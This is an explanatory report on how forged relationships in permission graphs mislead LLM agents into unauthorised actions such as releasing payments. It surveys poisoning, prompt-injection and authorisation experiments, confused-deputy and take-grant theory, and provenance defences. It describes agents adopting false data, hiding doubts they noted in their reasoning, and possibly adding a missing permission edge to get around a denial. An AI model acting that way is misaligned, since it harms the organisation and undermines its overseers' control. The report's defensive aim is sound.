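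By contrast, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a checking tool that was always right. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. So at least one newer model will check when checking has no downside and the prompt invites it. A company still has to provide a reliable source to check against.

### Warnings and labels

Agents don't always report their doubts. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents that adopted false search results or calculations warned the user in only 4 percent of their final answers. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of the runs in which they adopted a false calculation, and they often wrote down the correct value before giving the wrong one. If a payments agent behaved like this, its reasoning log might contain a doubt about Dana that it never reported to the person responsible for the payment.

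Labels on the data had little influence. Yang and colleagues marked false search results as having low reliability and told six models to take the label into account. The models' average adoption of these results fell only from 75 to 70 percent. The named source made almost no difference, as adoption was 72 percent whether the results were attributed to Reddit or Reuters.

Bronder also tried longer labels, which described the record as unchecked and warned that retrieving it did not verify it. Claude Opus 5 still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 conversations, compared with 14 of 24 without the labels. When the record was correct, the model used it in only 3 of 12 conversations, compared with 11 of 12 without them. In this test the labels reduced the use of true records but not of false ones, though the samples are small and the new version changed several things at once.

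### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced the nine in the main *Oracle Poisoning* test, and no publicly known study has repeated the test with them. The closest later evidence comes from web search. Yang and colleagues replaced correct answers in search results with plausible wrong ones, such as a former German chancellor's name in place of the current one's. Fourteen models, many of them small, adopted the wrong answer 68 percent of the time on average. Four more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did so about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, these four switched to the wrong answer 33 to 40 percent of the time.

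These rates are lower than those in *Oracle Poisoning*, but the models had often learned the correct answer in training, so the false result had to override it. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false results more often for facts that change quickly, which they are less likely to have learned. Team memberships also change quickly, and a company's internal memberships are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

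In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave security agents false write-ups about software vulnerabilities. They found that whether an agent adopted a claim depended mainly on what evidence it had to refute it. They distinguish claims that an agent can check against material it has been given, claims that it can judge only from its own knowledge, and claims that it could refute only with evidence it cannot see. Agents tended to reject claims that the code they were given contradicted. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected some claims that had fooled Claude Opus 4, but both models adopted others.

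This fits the differences between the *Oracle Poisoning* scenarios. A model knows from its training that writing passwords into a program is bad practice, so it resists the false code examples, but it can't tell from general knowledge whether a particular sanitiser exists. The same is true of Dana's membership of treasury, so a more knowledgeable model would be no better at spotting the forgery unless it had another source or was more inclined to consult one.

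### Permission questions

None of the *Oracle Poisoning* scenarios involved an access decision, but there are good reasons to expect a similar result for one. "May Dana approve payment 117?" is a yes/no question, the evidence is a short path in a graph, and a false membership looks ordinary. However, models might be more cautious about releasing money than about assessing code, and a company can instruct its agent to refuse in doubtful cases.

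A permission graph also differs from a code graph in what makes a record false. The code graph describes source code that exists elsewhere, so an agent can check the code and find that the sanitiser is missing. In many systems, the membership edge itself gives Dana her authority, so it is false only in the sense that nobody entitled to add her to treasury did so. To discover this, an agent would need a record of who decided to add her, which may not exist.

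Two other studies did test authorisation, but neither used a graph or an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) asked models to approve or refuse 40 risky requests that would have been acceptable with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 40 percent of the requests when they came with no claim of authorisation. It approved 98.5 percent when a note said, without evidence, that the action was authorised, and 6 percent when the note marked the same claim as unverified.

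Other models approved requests despite the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4 percent of the requests with no claim and 99 percent with a claim marked as unverified. Telling models to reject unverified claims did not reliably solve the problem, because some remained vulnerable and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Most of the eleven models were small or old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But an ordinary edge in a permission graph resembles the bare note, since it records that Dana belongs to treasury but not whether anyone verified it.

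*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports the closest test of permissions. One model read an organisation's history and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. A second model then received a request and had to act using only that memory. The tasks covered purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. In one case, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee until an approver restricted it to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", although that record had no authority to change permissions. The first model added refreshments to the buyer's permission, so an order for refreshments then looked authorised.

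When the memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, the second model carried it out in 99 percent of trials. Cerruti and colleagues had first checked that the two models in this role made no mistakes when the memory was correct. When they then replaced the wrong memories with correct ones and repeated the requests, the unauthorised actions almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the false permission caused them. The errors in the memory arose by accident, but the second model had no information about their origin, so it would probably treat a deliberate forgery the same way.

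It isn't clear that people would do better. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not compare the agents with people, and they acknowledge that a security analyst might also trust a plausible node. A clerk who looked up the approvers for an account and found Dana among them would probably accept that too. A deterministic engine would accept false data more readily than a person or an agent. It would follow a path through a team called "hack_treasury_v2", whereas all three models in the skill test rejected a sanitiser with a name like that.

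## How a false answer becomes an unauthorised action

A false answer does no harm until a system acts on it. Suppose someone has nested the support team inside treasury, the change that creates 8,000 new person-payment pairs. On Tuesday morning, Dana asks the payments agent to release payment 117, which is for $4,000. The company's logs might then contain these lines:

```
10:02:11  chat      dana       asks agent to release payment 117
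10:02:12  engine    pay-agent  check: may dana approve payment 117?
10:02:12  engine    result     allow (support > treasury > operating > 117)
10:02:14  payments  pay-agent  release payment 117
10:02:15  payments  result     released, $4,000
10:02:16  graph     pay-agent  add: payment 117 approved by dana
```

Every log line accurately records what happened. An auditor would see a logged-in user, a completed check and a payment below the limit. The false edge appears only in the graph's change log, perhaps weeks earlier, among routine changes made by an import or an administrator.

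### From request to payment

Dana may not be the forger. If the payments application shows people the payments they may approve, all 200 would appear in her queue after the change, and she might assume that she had been given more responsibility. For the chain to continue, the agent must accept requests from her and link them to her identity. A company could break the chain here by letting only treasury staff use the agent, as long as its list of treasury staff doesn't come from the same graph.

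The false edge can lead to an unauthorised action only if the query runs on a copy of the graph that already contains the edge and follows nested teams. A faulty query that stopped at treasury's direct members would accidentally protect the company in this case.

The path must also satisfy every condition in the rule. The payment is under $10,000 and 10:02 is within office hours, so only a condition that used data from outside the graph, such as a job code in Dana's access token, could stop her.

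When an engine makes the decision, a false path automatically leads to "allow". A language model must first accept the path as genuine, which models almost always did with competent forgeries in the yes/no tests on code graphs. Checking an independent source could still prevent the unauthorised action.

The agent then calls the payment system with its own credentials, which cover all three accounts because the agent works for the whole treasury team. The payment system accepts these credentials and releases the money. It may never receive Dana's name. It could prevent the unauthorised payment by keeping its own list of approvers or by requiring a second person to confirm the payment.

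The agent records the approval in the graph after the money has gone, and that record can help the next false payment get approved. In the *Oracle Poisoning* experiments, false claims were more convincing when the forger added supporting records. Here, the agent adds a supporting record itself. By Friday, Dana might have approved 30 payments, and a reviewer could easily conclude that approving payments is part of her job.

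The forger might also delete the nesting edge after the payment, and a check on Friday would then return "deny". If the agent stored the path it relied on with each approval, Tuesday's "allow" would be easier to explain.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who is not entitled to that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

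Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and that extra permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, so a user without one could not have caused the damage.

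The payments agent also has two sources of authority, Dana's request and its own account. The permission check is meant to keep them apart by establishing whether Dana has any authority before the agent uses its own. The false edge makes this check pass when it should fail. Capabilities would have the same weakness if the company issued them based on the graph, because Dana would receive one for payment 117.

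Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the problem in terms of a set R, which contains every permitted pair of a source and a resource:

```
confused deputy:  (user, target) ∉ R   and   (agent, target) ∈ R
```

In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers.

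Siu and colleagues treat memory poisoning separately. An agent reads in a malicious document that Alice has temporary administrator rights, stores this in its memory, and later acts as if the pair (Alice, database) were in R. This is closer to Dana's case, because the agent is wrong about what the user may do.

Both definitions compare the action with the true R. At the payments company, the only stored version of R is the graph that the forger changed. That graph includes Dana's pair with payment 117, which is not in the true R, so an agent that consults it finds nothing wrong. The framework's other tests don't catch the problem either. They check whether the task is acceptable, whether the action serves it, and whether the instruction came from an authenticated source. Dana is logged in, and she asked for the payment to be released.

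*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes a broader "trust-authorization mismatch", in which an agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with the data it reads. The survey divides an agent's work into forming beliefs, forming intentions and obtaining permission. In the payments company, the false edge gives the agent a false belief, the agent sensibly forms an intention to pay based on that belief, and its credentials remain as broad as before.

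Shi and colleagues propose scoring trust and risk, and allowing an action only if trust divided by risk reaches a threshold. In their example of an agent that buys tickets by phone, the action has a risk of 0.9 and the threshold is 1.2. Trust can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1.11, and the system would not release any such payment automatically. A lower threshold would let payments through but wouldn't distinguish Dana from Omar. The scheme gives internal data more trust than outside data, and both of their paths come from an internal database.

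### Agents that can change permissions

If the agent's graph tool also accepts write queries, Dana could get the agent itself to add the false edge. She could tell it that support has merged with treasury and ask it to update the graph. The database would accept the change because the agent's account is allowed to make it. When she then asked for payment 117, the check would return "allow". The agent would already have been a confused deputy when it wrote the edge, before she asked for the payment.

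An agent might even do this without a deceptive request. Suppose Dana asks it to clear a queue of payments by noon, and the engine denies the request because the graph has no path that authorises her. An agent with write access could treat the missing edge as a fault and add it.

The same problem arises if the agent can only read the graph but one of its users can write to it. A manager with no approval rights might be allowed to edit team memberships, and could add themselves to the treasury team before asking for the payment. A permission check establishes only what the manager may do now. Computer scientists in the 1970s studied the harder question of what rights someone could eventually acquire.

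### The take-grant model

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, studied this question in the take-grant model. Its graph contains subjects, such as people and running programs, and objects, such as files. Edges carry rights, and two of these, "take" and "grant", let subjects pass rights around. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for how a subject x can change the graph:

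```
take:    if x has "take" over y, and y has a right to z,
         x can acquire that right to z
grant:   if x has "grant" over y, and x has a right to z,
         x can give y that right to z
create:  x can create a new node and give itself any rights to it
remove:  x can delete its own rights to any node
```

Bishop and Snyder (1979) give a one-step example in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. Abel has the "take" right over Baker, and Baker may read a file, so Abel can take the right to read it. If Dana's team ran the payments agent's server and could copy its credentials, Dana would in effect have the "take" right over the agent and could acquire any right the agent has.

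Rights can also travel in a less obvious direction. Suppose a support agent has "grant" over a treasury agent, so it can give rights to the treasury agent but can't take any. The treasury agent may approve payments on the operating account. A four-step derivation from Snyder, adapted to the company, moves that right to the support agent:

```
start:  support agent has "grant" over treasury agent
        treasury agent has "approve" on operating account

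1. support agent creates a folder, with "take" and "grant" over it
2. support agent gives treasury agent "grant" over the folder
3. treasury agent gives the folder "approve" on operating account
4. support agent takes "approve" on operating account from the folder

end:    support agent has "approve" on operating account
```

Each step follows one of the rules. Step 3 needs the treasury agent's cooperation. A person might wonder why a folder needs approval rights, but an agent instructed to share whatever a joint task required might not.

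When a graph contains only subjects, Dana could obtain a right with everyone's help exactly when somebody already has the right and a chain of "take" or "grant" edges, pointing in any direction, connects that person to Dana. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

Snyder also defines theft, in which nobody who originally had the right grants it to anyone else. To steal an approval right, Dana must be able to obtain "take" over someone who has it. The victim can still help by mistake, for example by giving Dana "take" over a third node that leads back to the victim.

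The model can overstate the danger because it assumes people will cooperate whenever the rules let them. It can also miss leaks of information. Bishop and Snyder describe a user who copies a private file into a shared mailbox, where someone else reads it without ever gaining a right to the file. An agent that reads salary data and writes a summary to shared memory would leak information in the same way.

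### The undecidability result

Few companies restrict changes to four rules. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a more general model based on an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The designers of a system can define their own commands for changing the table, such as this one for the payments company:

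```
command add_approver(manager, person, account)
  if "own" is in (manager, account)
  then enter "approve" into (person, account)
```

A command may check whether certain rights are present, add or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. It leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't have it. A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks it.

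Many leaks, such as Omar's appointment to treasury, are harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before testing for safety, because otherwise every administrator who can grant a right makes the system unsafe. An agent that edits permissions at users' request should stay in the table, because those users may be able to persuade it to leak a right.

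Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and its rights to itself record the symbol in that cell. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move, and a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every protection system could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

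Despite this result, a company can still analyse its own rules. Safety is decidable if every command performs only one operation, but that restriction is unrealistic because creating a file and recording its owner takes two. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, including one in a proof about these restricted systems. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the calculation is probably too slow for large systems.

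In the take-grant model, it is quick to work out whether someone could obtain a given right because the model's rules are so limited. This is a good reason for a company to keep its own rules for changing permissions few and simple. The question is also easy to answer when an agent has an unrestricted write tool, but only because anyone who can persuade the agent can obtain any right.

Shi and colleagues also present an undecidability proof, but theirs concerns whether an agent will ever take a forbidden action. They conclude that fixed permissions can't govern agents. That goes too far, because a gateway can refuse a forbidden call when the agent makes it, without having to predict what the agent will do.

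### Attack paths in company directories

Company directories, which record accounts, groups and computers, show how far such chains reach in practice. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied the threat of what they call an identity snowball attack in an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. In this attack, an attacker takes over one computer, uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over other computers they administer, and repeats the process.

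One study's attack graph links computers to the accounts logged in on them, accounts to their groups, and both accounts and groups to the computers they administer. In one example, an attacker who controls Alice's desktop can act as Alice and use her membership of a project group to take over the project's test computer. In the organisation studied, someone who took over almost any machine could then take over many others.

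Many of the edges had ordinary explanations. Staff changed jobs and kept their old rights. An administrator might give a large group access to a demonstration machine because nobody had chosen the presenter yet, then forget to revoke it. Dunagan and colleagues describe these as "locally reasonable decisions" that add up to an unacceptable risk for the whole organisation.

The Heat-ray software looks for small sets of edges whose removal would cut off large parts of the graph. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the software learns which changes are practical. After an administrator had spent a few hours doing this, the software had identified changes that would cut by 96 percent the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start. This is strong evidence that a few edges can account for most of the risk, although the detailed analysis covers only one organisation.

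SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes similar chains found with BloodHound, the company's tool for mapping them. The report distinguishes an access graph, which records who may use which resources, from an attack graph, which also records how one person could gain control of another's identity. Anyone with the right to add members to a group can join it, though that right may look like routine administration in an access review. If Dana could add members to the night-shift team, and that team belonged to treasury, she could add herself and then approve payments.

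SpecterOps has also found organisations in which every ordinary user was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed, because the users never used that access, but an attacker who took over one of their accounts would use it immediately.

The "ESX Admins" flaw, which Microsoft disclosed in July 2024, is closer to a false relationship. VMware's ESXi software runs virtual computers, and when connected to a company directory it gave full control to any group named "ESX Admins". It checked the group's name but not its unique identifier. Anyone allowed to create groups could therefore create one with that name, join it and take over the servers. The directory correctly recorded the membership, but nobody responsible for the servers had decided to give that person control.

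In a separate white paper, SpecterOps (2025) describes an attack by the group Storm-0501. The attackers stole credentials and moved from one system to another until they had administrator rights over the company's directory. They then got into the cloud through weaknesses in the accounts that synchronised this directory with Microsoft's cloud directory. SpecterOps argues that standard access-governance products could not have prevented the attack, but it sells an alternative and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. SpecterOps doesn't mention an AI agent in its account, and the ESX Admins flaw didn't depend on one either.

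These cases suggest that someone forging data in a permission graph doesn't have to alter the treasury group directly. A false edge could put Dana in an obscure group that maintains the onboarding tool, which can write to the graph. Someone reviewing treasury's members would see nothing new until she used the tool to add herself to treasury. An agent that stores credentials for many users would also be an attractive target, much like a computer on which all of them are logged in.

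### Chains with several agents

When agents work in teams, one may pass on a claim, another may approve it, and a third may make the payment. Siu and colleagues exclude delegation between agents from their framework. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models it by separating these roles. One graph records who can send messages to whom, and another records who can request an action and whether a tool checks the request. A third structure lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is sufficient.

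The study's main measure is the authority cut, the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid approval for a false claim:

```
authority cut for action x  =  size of the smallest group
                               whose signatures authorise x
```

The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the policy requires any two of three signers. The measure assumes that each signer controls a separate credential and that honest signers don't approve unsupported claims. By analogy, the payments company's graph has a cut of one, because any single account with write access can nest support inside treasury. Requiring two accounts to approve the change would raise the cut to two only if different people or programs controlled them.

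Zhu and colleagues tested four models on simulated tasks such as reimbursing an expense. In one experiment, each model faced 240 cases in which the claim was false and its proof of approval was invalid. Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the forbidden action, and GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8 percent of cases. Nemotron 3 Super requested it in 52.1 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 percent. The tool carried out none of these requests, because it checked every proof and rejected the invalid ones. When the researchers gave the models the correct information after a refusal, the models chose a safe next step in all 257 cases.

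The zero result comes from the tool's design and doesn't show that the models were careful. It also depends on the proof being invalid. In a separate test with Llama, the attacker sometimes controlled enough signers to produce a valid proof of a false claim. Every time, the model requested the action and the tool carried it out. When too few signers were compromised, this never happened. A false edge in a permission graph has the same effect as a valid proof of a false claim, because the engine can only check that the path satisfies the rule.

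That test involved 80 tasks and only one model, Llama. Claude and Nemotron failed preliminary checks of their behaviour, which the researchers acknowledge could exclude a model for being cautious. Llama's perfect record below the cut is weak evidence of how it behaves in general, because it often requested actions with invalid proofs in the other experiment.

In an earlier experiment with Claude, stricter signing rules reduced false actions but also stopped the model from acting on almost all true claims. When one signature was enough and the attacker controlled that signer, Claude requested the false action in 40 percent of cases. When the policy required any two of three signers and the attacker controlled two, this fell to 3.3 percent, but Claude also acted on only 0.8 percent of true claims.

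Signed messages didn't help the models distinguish true claims from false ones. When a message came with an authenticated delegation of authority, Claude and Nemotron requested the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often in false cases. The increase in true cases was similar, as expected, because the researchers gave the models identical information in both. If a relay agent signed the message that Dana belongs to treasury, the payments agent might become more willing to pay without better reason to believe the message.

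The route a message took made little difference when its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons met the researchers' standard for a large effect, which required a difference of at least 10 percentage points. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, 10 of 27 comparisons met it, but no effect recurred in three models. In one setting, GPT-5.4's rate of false actions was 33 points lower on one route than on another, while Llama's was 7 points higher. The routes differed in several ways, so rewriting alone may not explain these differences.

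Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the whole chain from message to committed action. They excluded the results because some agents that forwarded messages had broken the required format, and the initial checks had examined only the last agent in the chain.

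## Checking where a relationship came from

A permission engine normally checks only that a path exists. It could also check the provenance of each edge on that path, the record of who or what created or changed the edge, when, and from which source. Companies and researchers use "provenance check" for several tests. Each test below can catch a false relationship that the one before it misses.

### Signed entries

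The simplest test is whether a known source wrote a relationship and whether anyone has changed it since. Some graphs already store part of the information needed for this test. *SSKG Hub* (2026) describes a Neo4j platform for sustainability standards that links each relationship to its source document and, where possible, to the page and sentence. It also records who created and last updated each relationship, and it marks relationships as deleted instead of erasing them.

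Fields that record where an edge came from help an investigator, but their reliability depends on who filled them in, and someone who can write directly to the database can usually change them along with the edge. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems record their actions, separates records that the surrounding software logged from those that a model or a person inferred later and those that the agent itself declared. If the payments agent adds an edge and enters "personnel system" as the source, that entry is only the agent's own declaration. No system in the survey's main comparison was reported to sign its records or protect them against later changes, so anyone relying on those records has to trust whoever holds the log.

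Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose adding a signed hash to each entry in a graph that agents read. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. The signature would tie the entry to the event that created it, such as a nightly import or an administrator's action. For Omar's membership, it might work like this:

```
edge       =  Omar, member of, treasury, expires 31 December
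event      =  import 4471, from the personnel system
signature  =  sign(import service's private key, hash(edge, event))
```

The engine recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the import service's public key. If someone has extended the expiry date by a year, the hash no longer matches. Someone with the database password could add Dana to treasury, but they couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key. These checks would catch altered properties, which agents accepted even when they could compare the graph with an earlier snapshot.

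Nobody has tested the proposal on a graph that agents query, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list it as future work. In their version, the agent would receive unsigned entries marked with a flag. It seems safer for the engine to discard those entries before the traversal, because warning labels changed agents' behaviour little in other experiments.

Signing individual edges does not protect against someone deleting an edge or restoring an old one. If someone deletes Omar's suspension, there is no entry left to check, so the personnel system would also have to sign the complete list of suspensions. After Omar leaves treasury, someone could restore his old membership edge with its genuine signature, and it would still pass the check unless each signature carries a version number or expires quickly.

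The larger gap is that a signature only identifies the writer. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, notes that authenticating a source does not show that the source is honest, accurate or independent of other sources. If someone at the help desk changes Dana's department to "Treasury", the nightly import will create her membership edge with a valid signature.

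### The tool a value came from

Another kind of check traces a value from its source to the action that uses it. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains the line "approver: Dana" and the payments agent copies her name from it. The permission graph may be accurate, but the agent took the approver's name from the wrong source.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a defence called AuthGraph that looks for this mistake. It builds two graphs for each task, neither of which is a permission graph. The authorisation graph lists the tool calls that the task should need and, for each important parameter, the tools whose output may supply its value. A planning model writes this graph from the user's request and the list of available tools before the agent has read any outside data, so text hidden in an email or web page can't influence it. The second graph records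 what the agent did, including any steps that hidden instructions caused it to take.

A checker then compares the two. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has edited a hotel listing to recommend the flight code EVIL-123. The authorisation graph allows a flight code only from the flight search, so the checker looks for EVIL-123 in that tool's raw output. It finds only FL-456 and FL-789, so it blocks the booking. The checker also blocks tool calls unrelated to the task, such as a request to open the attacker's web page.

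Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks in which outside data contains hidden instructions. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40 to 1 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79 to 76 percent. Without the check on parameter sources, 18 percent of attacks succeeded instead of 1 percent. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, successful attacks fell from 39 to 2 percent. AuthGraph roughly doubles the running time and quadruples the amount of text that the models process.

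For the payments agent, the authorisation graph could require that the approver's name come from the permission graph. This would block a name taken from the invoice, but not one supplied by a false edge, because Dana's name would then come from the expected tool. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check passes if an attacker poisons the authoritative source itself. When the checker can't find an exact match for a value, it asks a language model, which may reject the value only if it can quote an injected instruction demanding it. The model would therefore have no grounds to reject a value that came from a false membership edge, which contains no instruction.

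The researchers also excluded from their results two missed attacks in which the user had told the agent to rely on a particular source. In an example of such an attack, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a project and says her details are in a certain file. An attacker has added an instruction in the file to invite the attacker's address instead, and the agent follows it. The agent uses the same tools and sources as it would without the attack, so AuthGraph can't distinguish the two runs. Wang and colleagues argue that this is not an authorisation failure, because the user chose to trust the file.

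That argument is reasonable when users risk only their own property, but weaker for a company payment. Dana may ask for the payment and the company may have told the agent to trust the graph, but neither choice gives the forger the right to decide who approves payments.

### The writer's entitlement

A signature can show who wrote an edge, and AuthGraph can show that the agent read it in the right place, but neither shows whether the writer was entitled to assert the relationship. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) calls this entitlement "standing" and studies it in coding agents that choose software packages.

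In each test, an agent had to choose between two competing packages. The registry supplied fields such as the date of the last release, and each publisher wrote its own package's description. In one case, connreef's last release was fourteen months newer than poolwarden's, and connreef had 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's publisher falsely wrote in its description that connreef's development had been frozen and that poolwarden was its successor. The agent installed poolwarden. The publisher used its own account and gave the agent no instructions.

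Louck and colleagues built 72 such cases from 24 pairs of invented packages. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 cases, and the open model gpt-oss:120b chose it in 58. The researchers found no steady improvement with newer or larger models, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will solve the problem.

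The attack succeeded in 69 of 72 cases when the attacker's package had a valid signature and in all 72 when it did not, a difference too small to show any benefit from the signature. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who had published the package, but that publisher had no special knowledge of a competitor's plans.

The researchers' rule for deciding whether a claim is admissible has four inputs: the speaker s, the subject u that the claim is about, the property p that it describes, and the value v that it gives:

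```
admissible(s, u, p, v)  if  s = u
                        or  s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)
```

A publisher may therefore describe its own package, but it may describe another package only if the registry has made the publisher an authority on that property. In the example, s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is the state of maintenance and v is "frozen". The claim is inadmissible because the speaker is not the subject and the registry has not made poolwarden an authority on other packages' maintenance. The value v does not affect the result, so software can apply the rule without finding out whether connreef's development has stopped, which no registry records.

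Applying the rule to a package description requires first extracting the claims from its prose. Louck and colleagues used a separate language model for this. It flagged all 72 false descriptions and only 6 of 645 pairs of genuine packages and products. Some of those six were real claims about a competitor, such as the claim that one package "runs faster" than another. Two extraction models flagged similar numbers of genuine pairs but mostly disagreed about which ones, so individual verdicts are less reliable than the overall rate suggests.

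The researchers then used the check as a defence. If it flagged a description, software deleted the offending sentence and the agent chose again. They compared this with other defences on 131 attacks that had succeeded against two undefended models, and on 348 honest choices.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices disturbed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then delete the sentence | 130 | 0 |
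| Delete every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard, which tests how far outside text caused an action | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL with a strict policy on where values come from | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL with a permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

The table shows why the source of a value is the wrong thing to test here. Every package name comes from the registry, so a policy either distrusts the registry and refuses every task, or trusts it and lets every attack through. The table doesn't show which system is best overall, because AttriGuard and CaMeL are published defences against hidden instructions, and Louck and colleagues wrote the CaMeL policies themselves.

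The gate's near-perfect score depends partly on the models. On thirteen other models, deleting the sentence failed to stop 44 of 426 successful attacks. In 28 of the 426 cases, the model still chose the attacker's package after the researchers deleted the whole description, so the false claim probably didn't cause some of the remaining choices. The researchers had predicted that the attack would survive on at most one of these models, but it survived on seven.

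An attacking model was also given a description of the check and tried to write templates that would pass it. Most did, but only by being so vague that they changed just 6 of 348 decisions.

Telling the agent who made each claim did not stop the attack, which still succeeded in all 72 cases after the researchers rewrote every description as a quotation from its publisher. The model often repeated the attribution and then treated the claim as a fact. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51. The strongest version, which marked the offending sentence and stated that it must not decide the choice, reduced them to 3. In those cases, the agent mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package. Software, not the agent, therefore has to act on the verdict, as the gate does.

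### A rule for treasury membership

Checking a writer's standing, meaning their entitlement to make a claim, may suit permissions better than software packages. Whether a package is maintained doesn't depend on who describes it, but a membership edge may be false only because nobody entitled to add the member did so. For such edges, checking the writer's entitlement comes close to checking whether the edge is true.

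A graph edge is easier to check than a paragraph of prose because it stores each part of the claim in a separate field. For "Dana is a member of treasury", these are the person, the relationship type and the team. The edge usually lacks only a record of who wrote it, which a signature can supply.

Copying the package rule directly would be dangerous, though. It lets speakers make claims about themselves, so if the subject of the edge is Dana, she could add herself to treasury. The subject has to be the party whose authority the edge gives away, which here is the treasury team. A suitable rule for a statement by s that x is a member of team t would be:

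```
counts(s, x, t)  if  a valid signature shows that s made the statement,
                 and s is not x,
                 and s owns t, or the owner of t has authorised s
                     to manage its members
```

The engine would follow a membership edge only if it passes this test. An edge written by the help desk would fail, even with a genuine signature, because the head of treasury has not authorised the help desk to choose treasury's members. The second condition stops managers who may edit the team from adding themselves, although they could still add an accomplice. For an edge that nests support inside treasury, s must not belong to support. Similar rules would cover the other edges on the path, and the account's owner would decide which teams may approve its payments.

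Computer scientists have studied rules of this kind for decades. Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2007), in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, present SecPAL, which has a syntax close to English and only three rules of deduction. Its phrase "can say" hands over the right to make a particular kind of statement. Virginia Tech's *Authorization SecPAL*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a computing cluster lets another service decide who counts as a researcher. The same pattern works for treasury:

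```
given:
1. Payments says TreasuryHead can say x is a member of treasury
2. TreasuryHead says Omar is a member of treasury
3. Payments says x can approve payment 117
       if x is a member of treasury

derived:
4. Payments says Omar is a member of treasury       (from 1 and 2)
5. Payments says Omar can approve payment 117       (from 3 and 4)
```

For Dana, the graph might contain "HelpDesk says Dana is a member of treasury". Payments has made no statement giving the help desk the right to say this, so the derivation never reaches line 4 and the engine denies her request.

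SecPAL also lets whoever delegates a right decide whether the recipient may pass it on, and limit how far, as Becker, Fournet and Gordon explain in *SecPAL*, the longer journal version. Payments could let the head of treasury appoint a deputy to manage the team during a holiday without letting the deputy appoint anyone else.

Gurevich and Neeman's *DKAL* presents a related language in which participants can quote what others have told them. Louck and colleagues point out that hearing a statement in DKAL establishes only that the speaker made it. The payments system could record that the help desk had said Dana was in treasury, but it would need a further rule before it could treat her as a member. The agents in the package study failed to distinguish what someone had said from what was established, even when the text named the speaker.

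In RT, a family of languages from the early 2000s, whoever defines a role has authority over it. This suits team membership especially well, because only the treasury team, or someone it trusts, can define who is a "treasury member".

These languages all require a reliable record of each statement's speaker. In a company graph, if the nightly import's account signs every membership edge, all the edges have the same speaker, and the company has to trust all of them or none. To avoid this, the import would have to pass on the name of the person who changed each personnel record. Dana's new edge would then carry the name of the help desk worker who edited her department, and it would fail the test.

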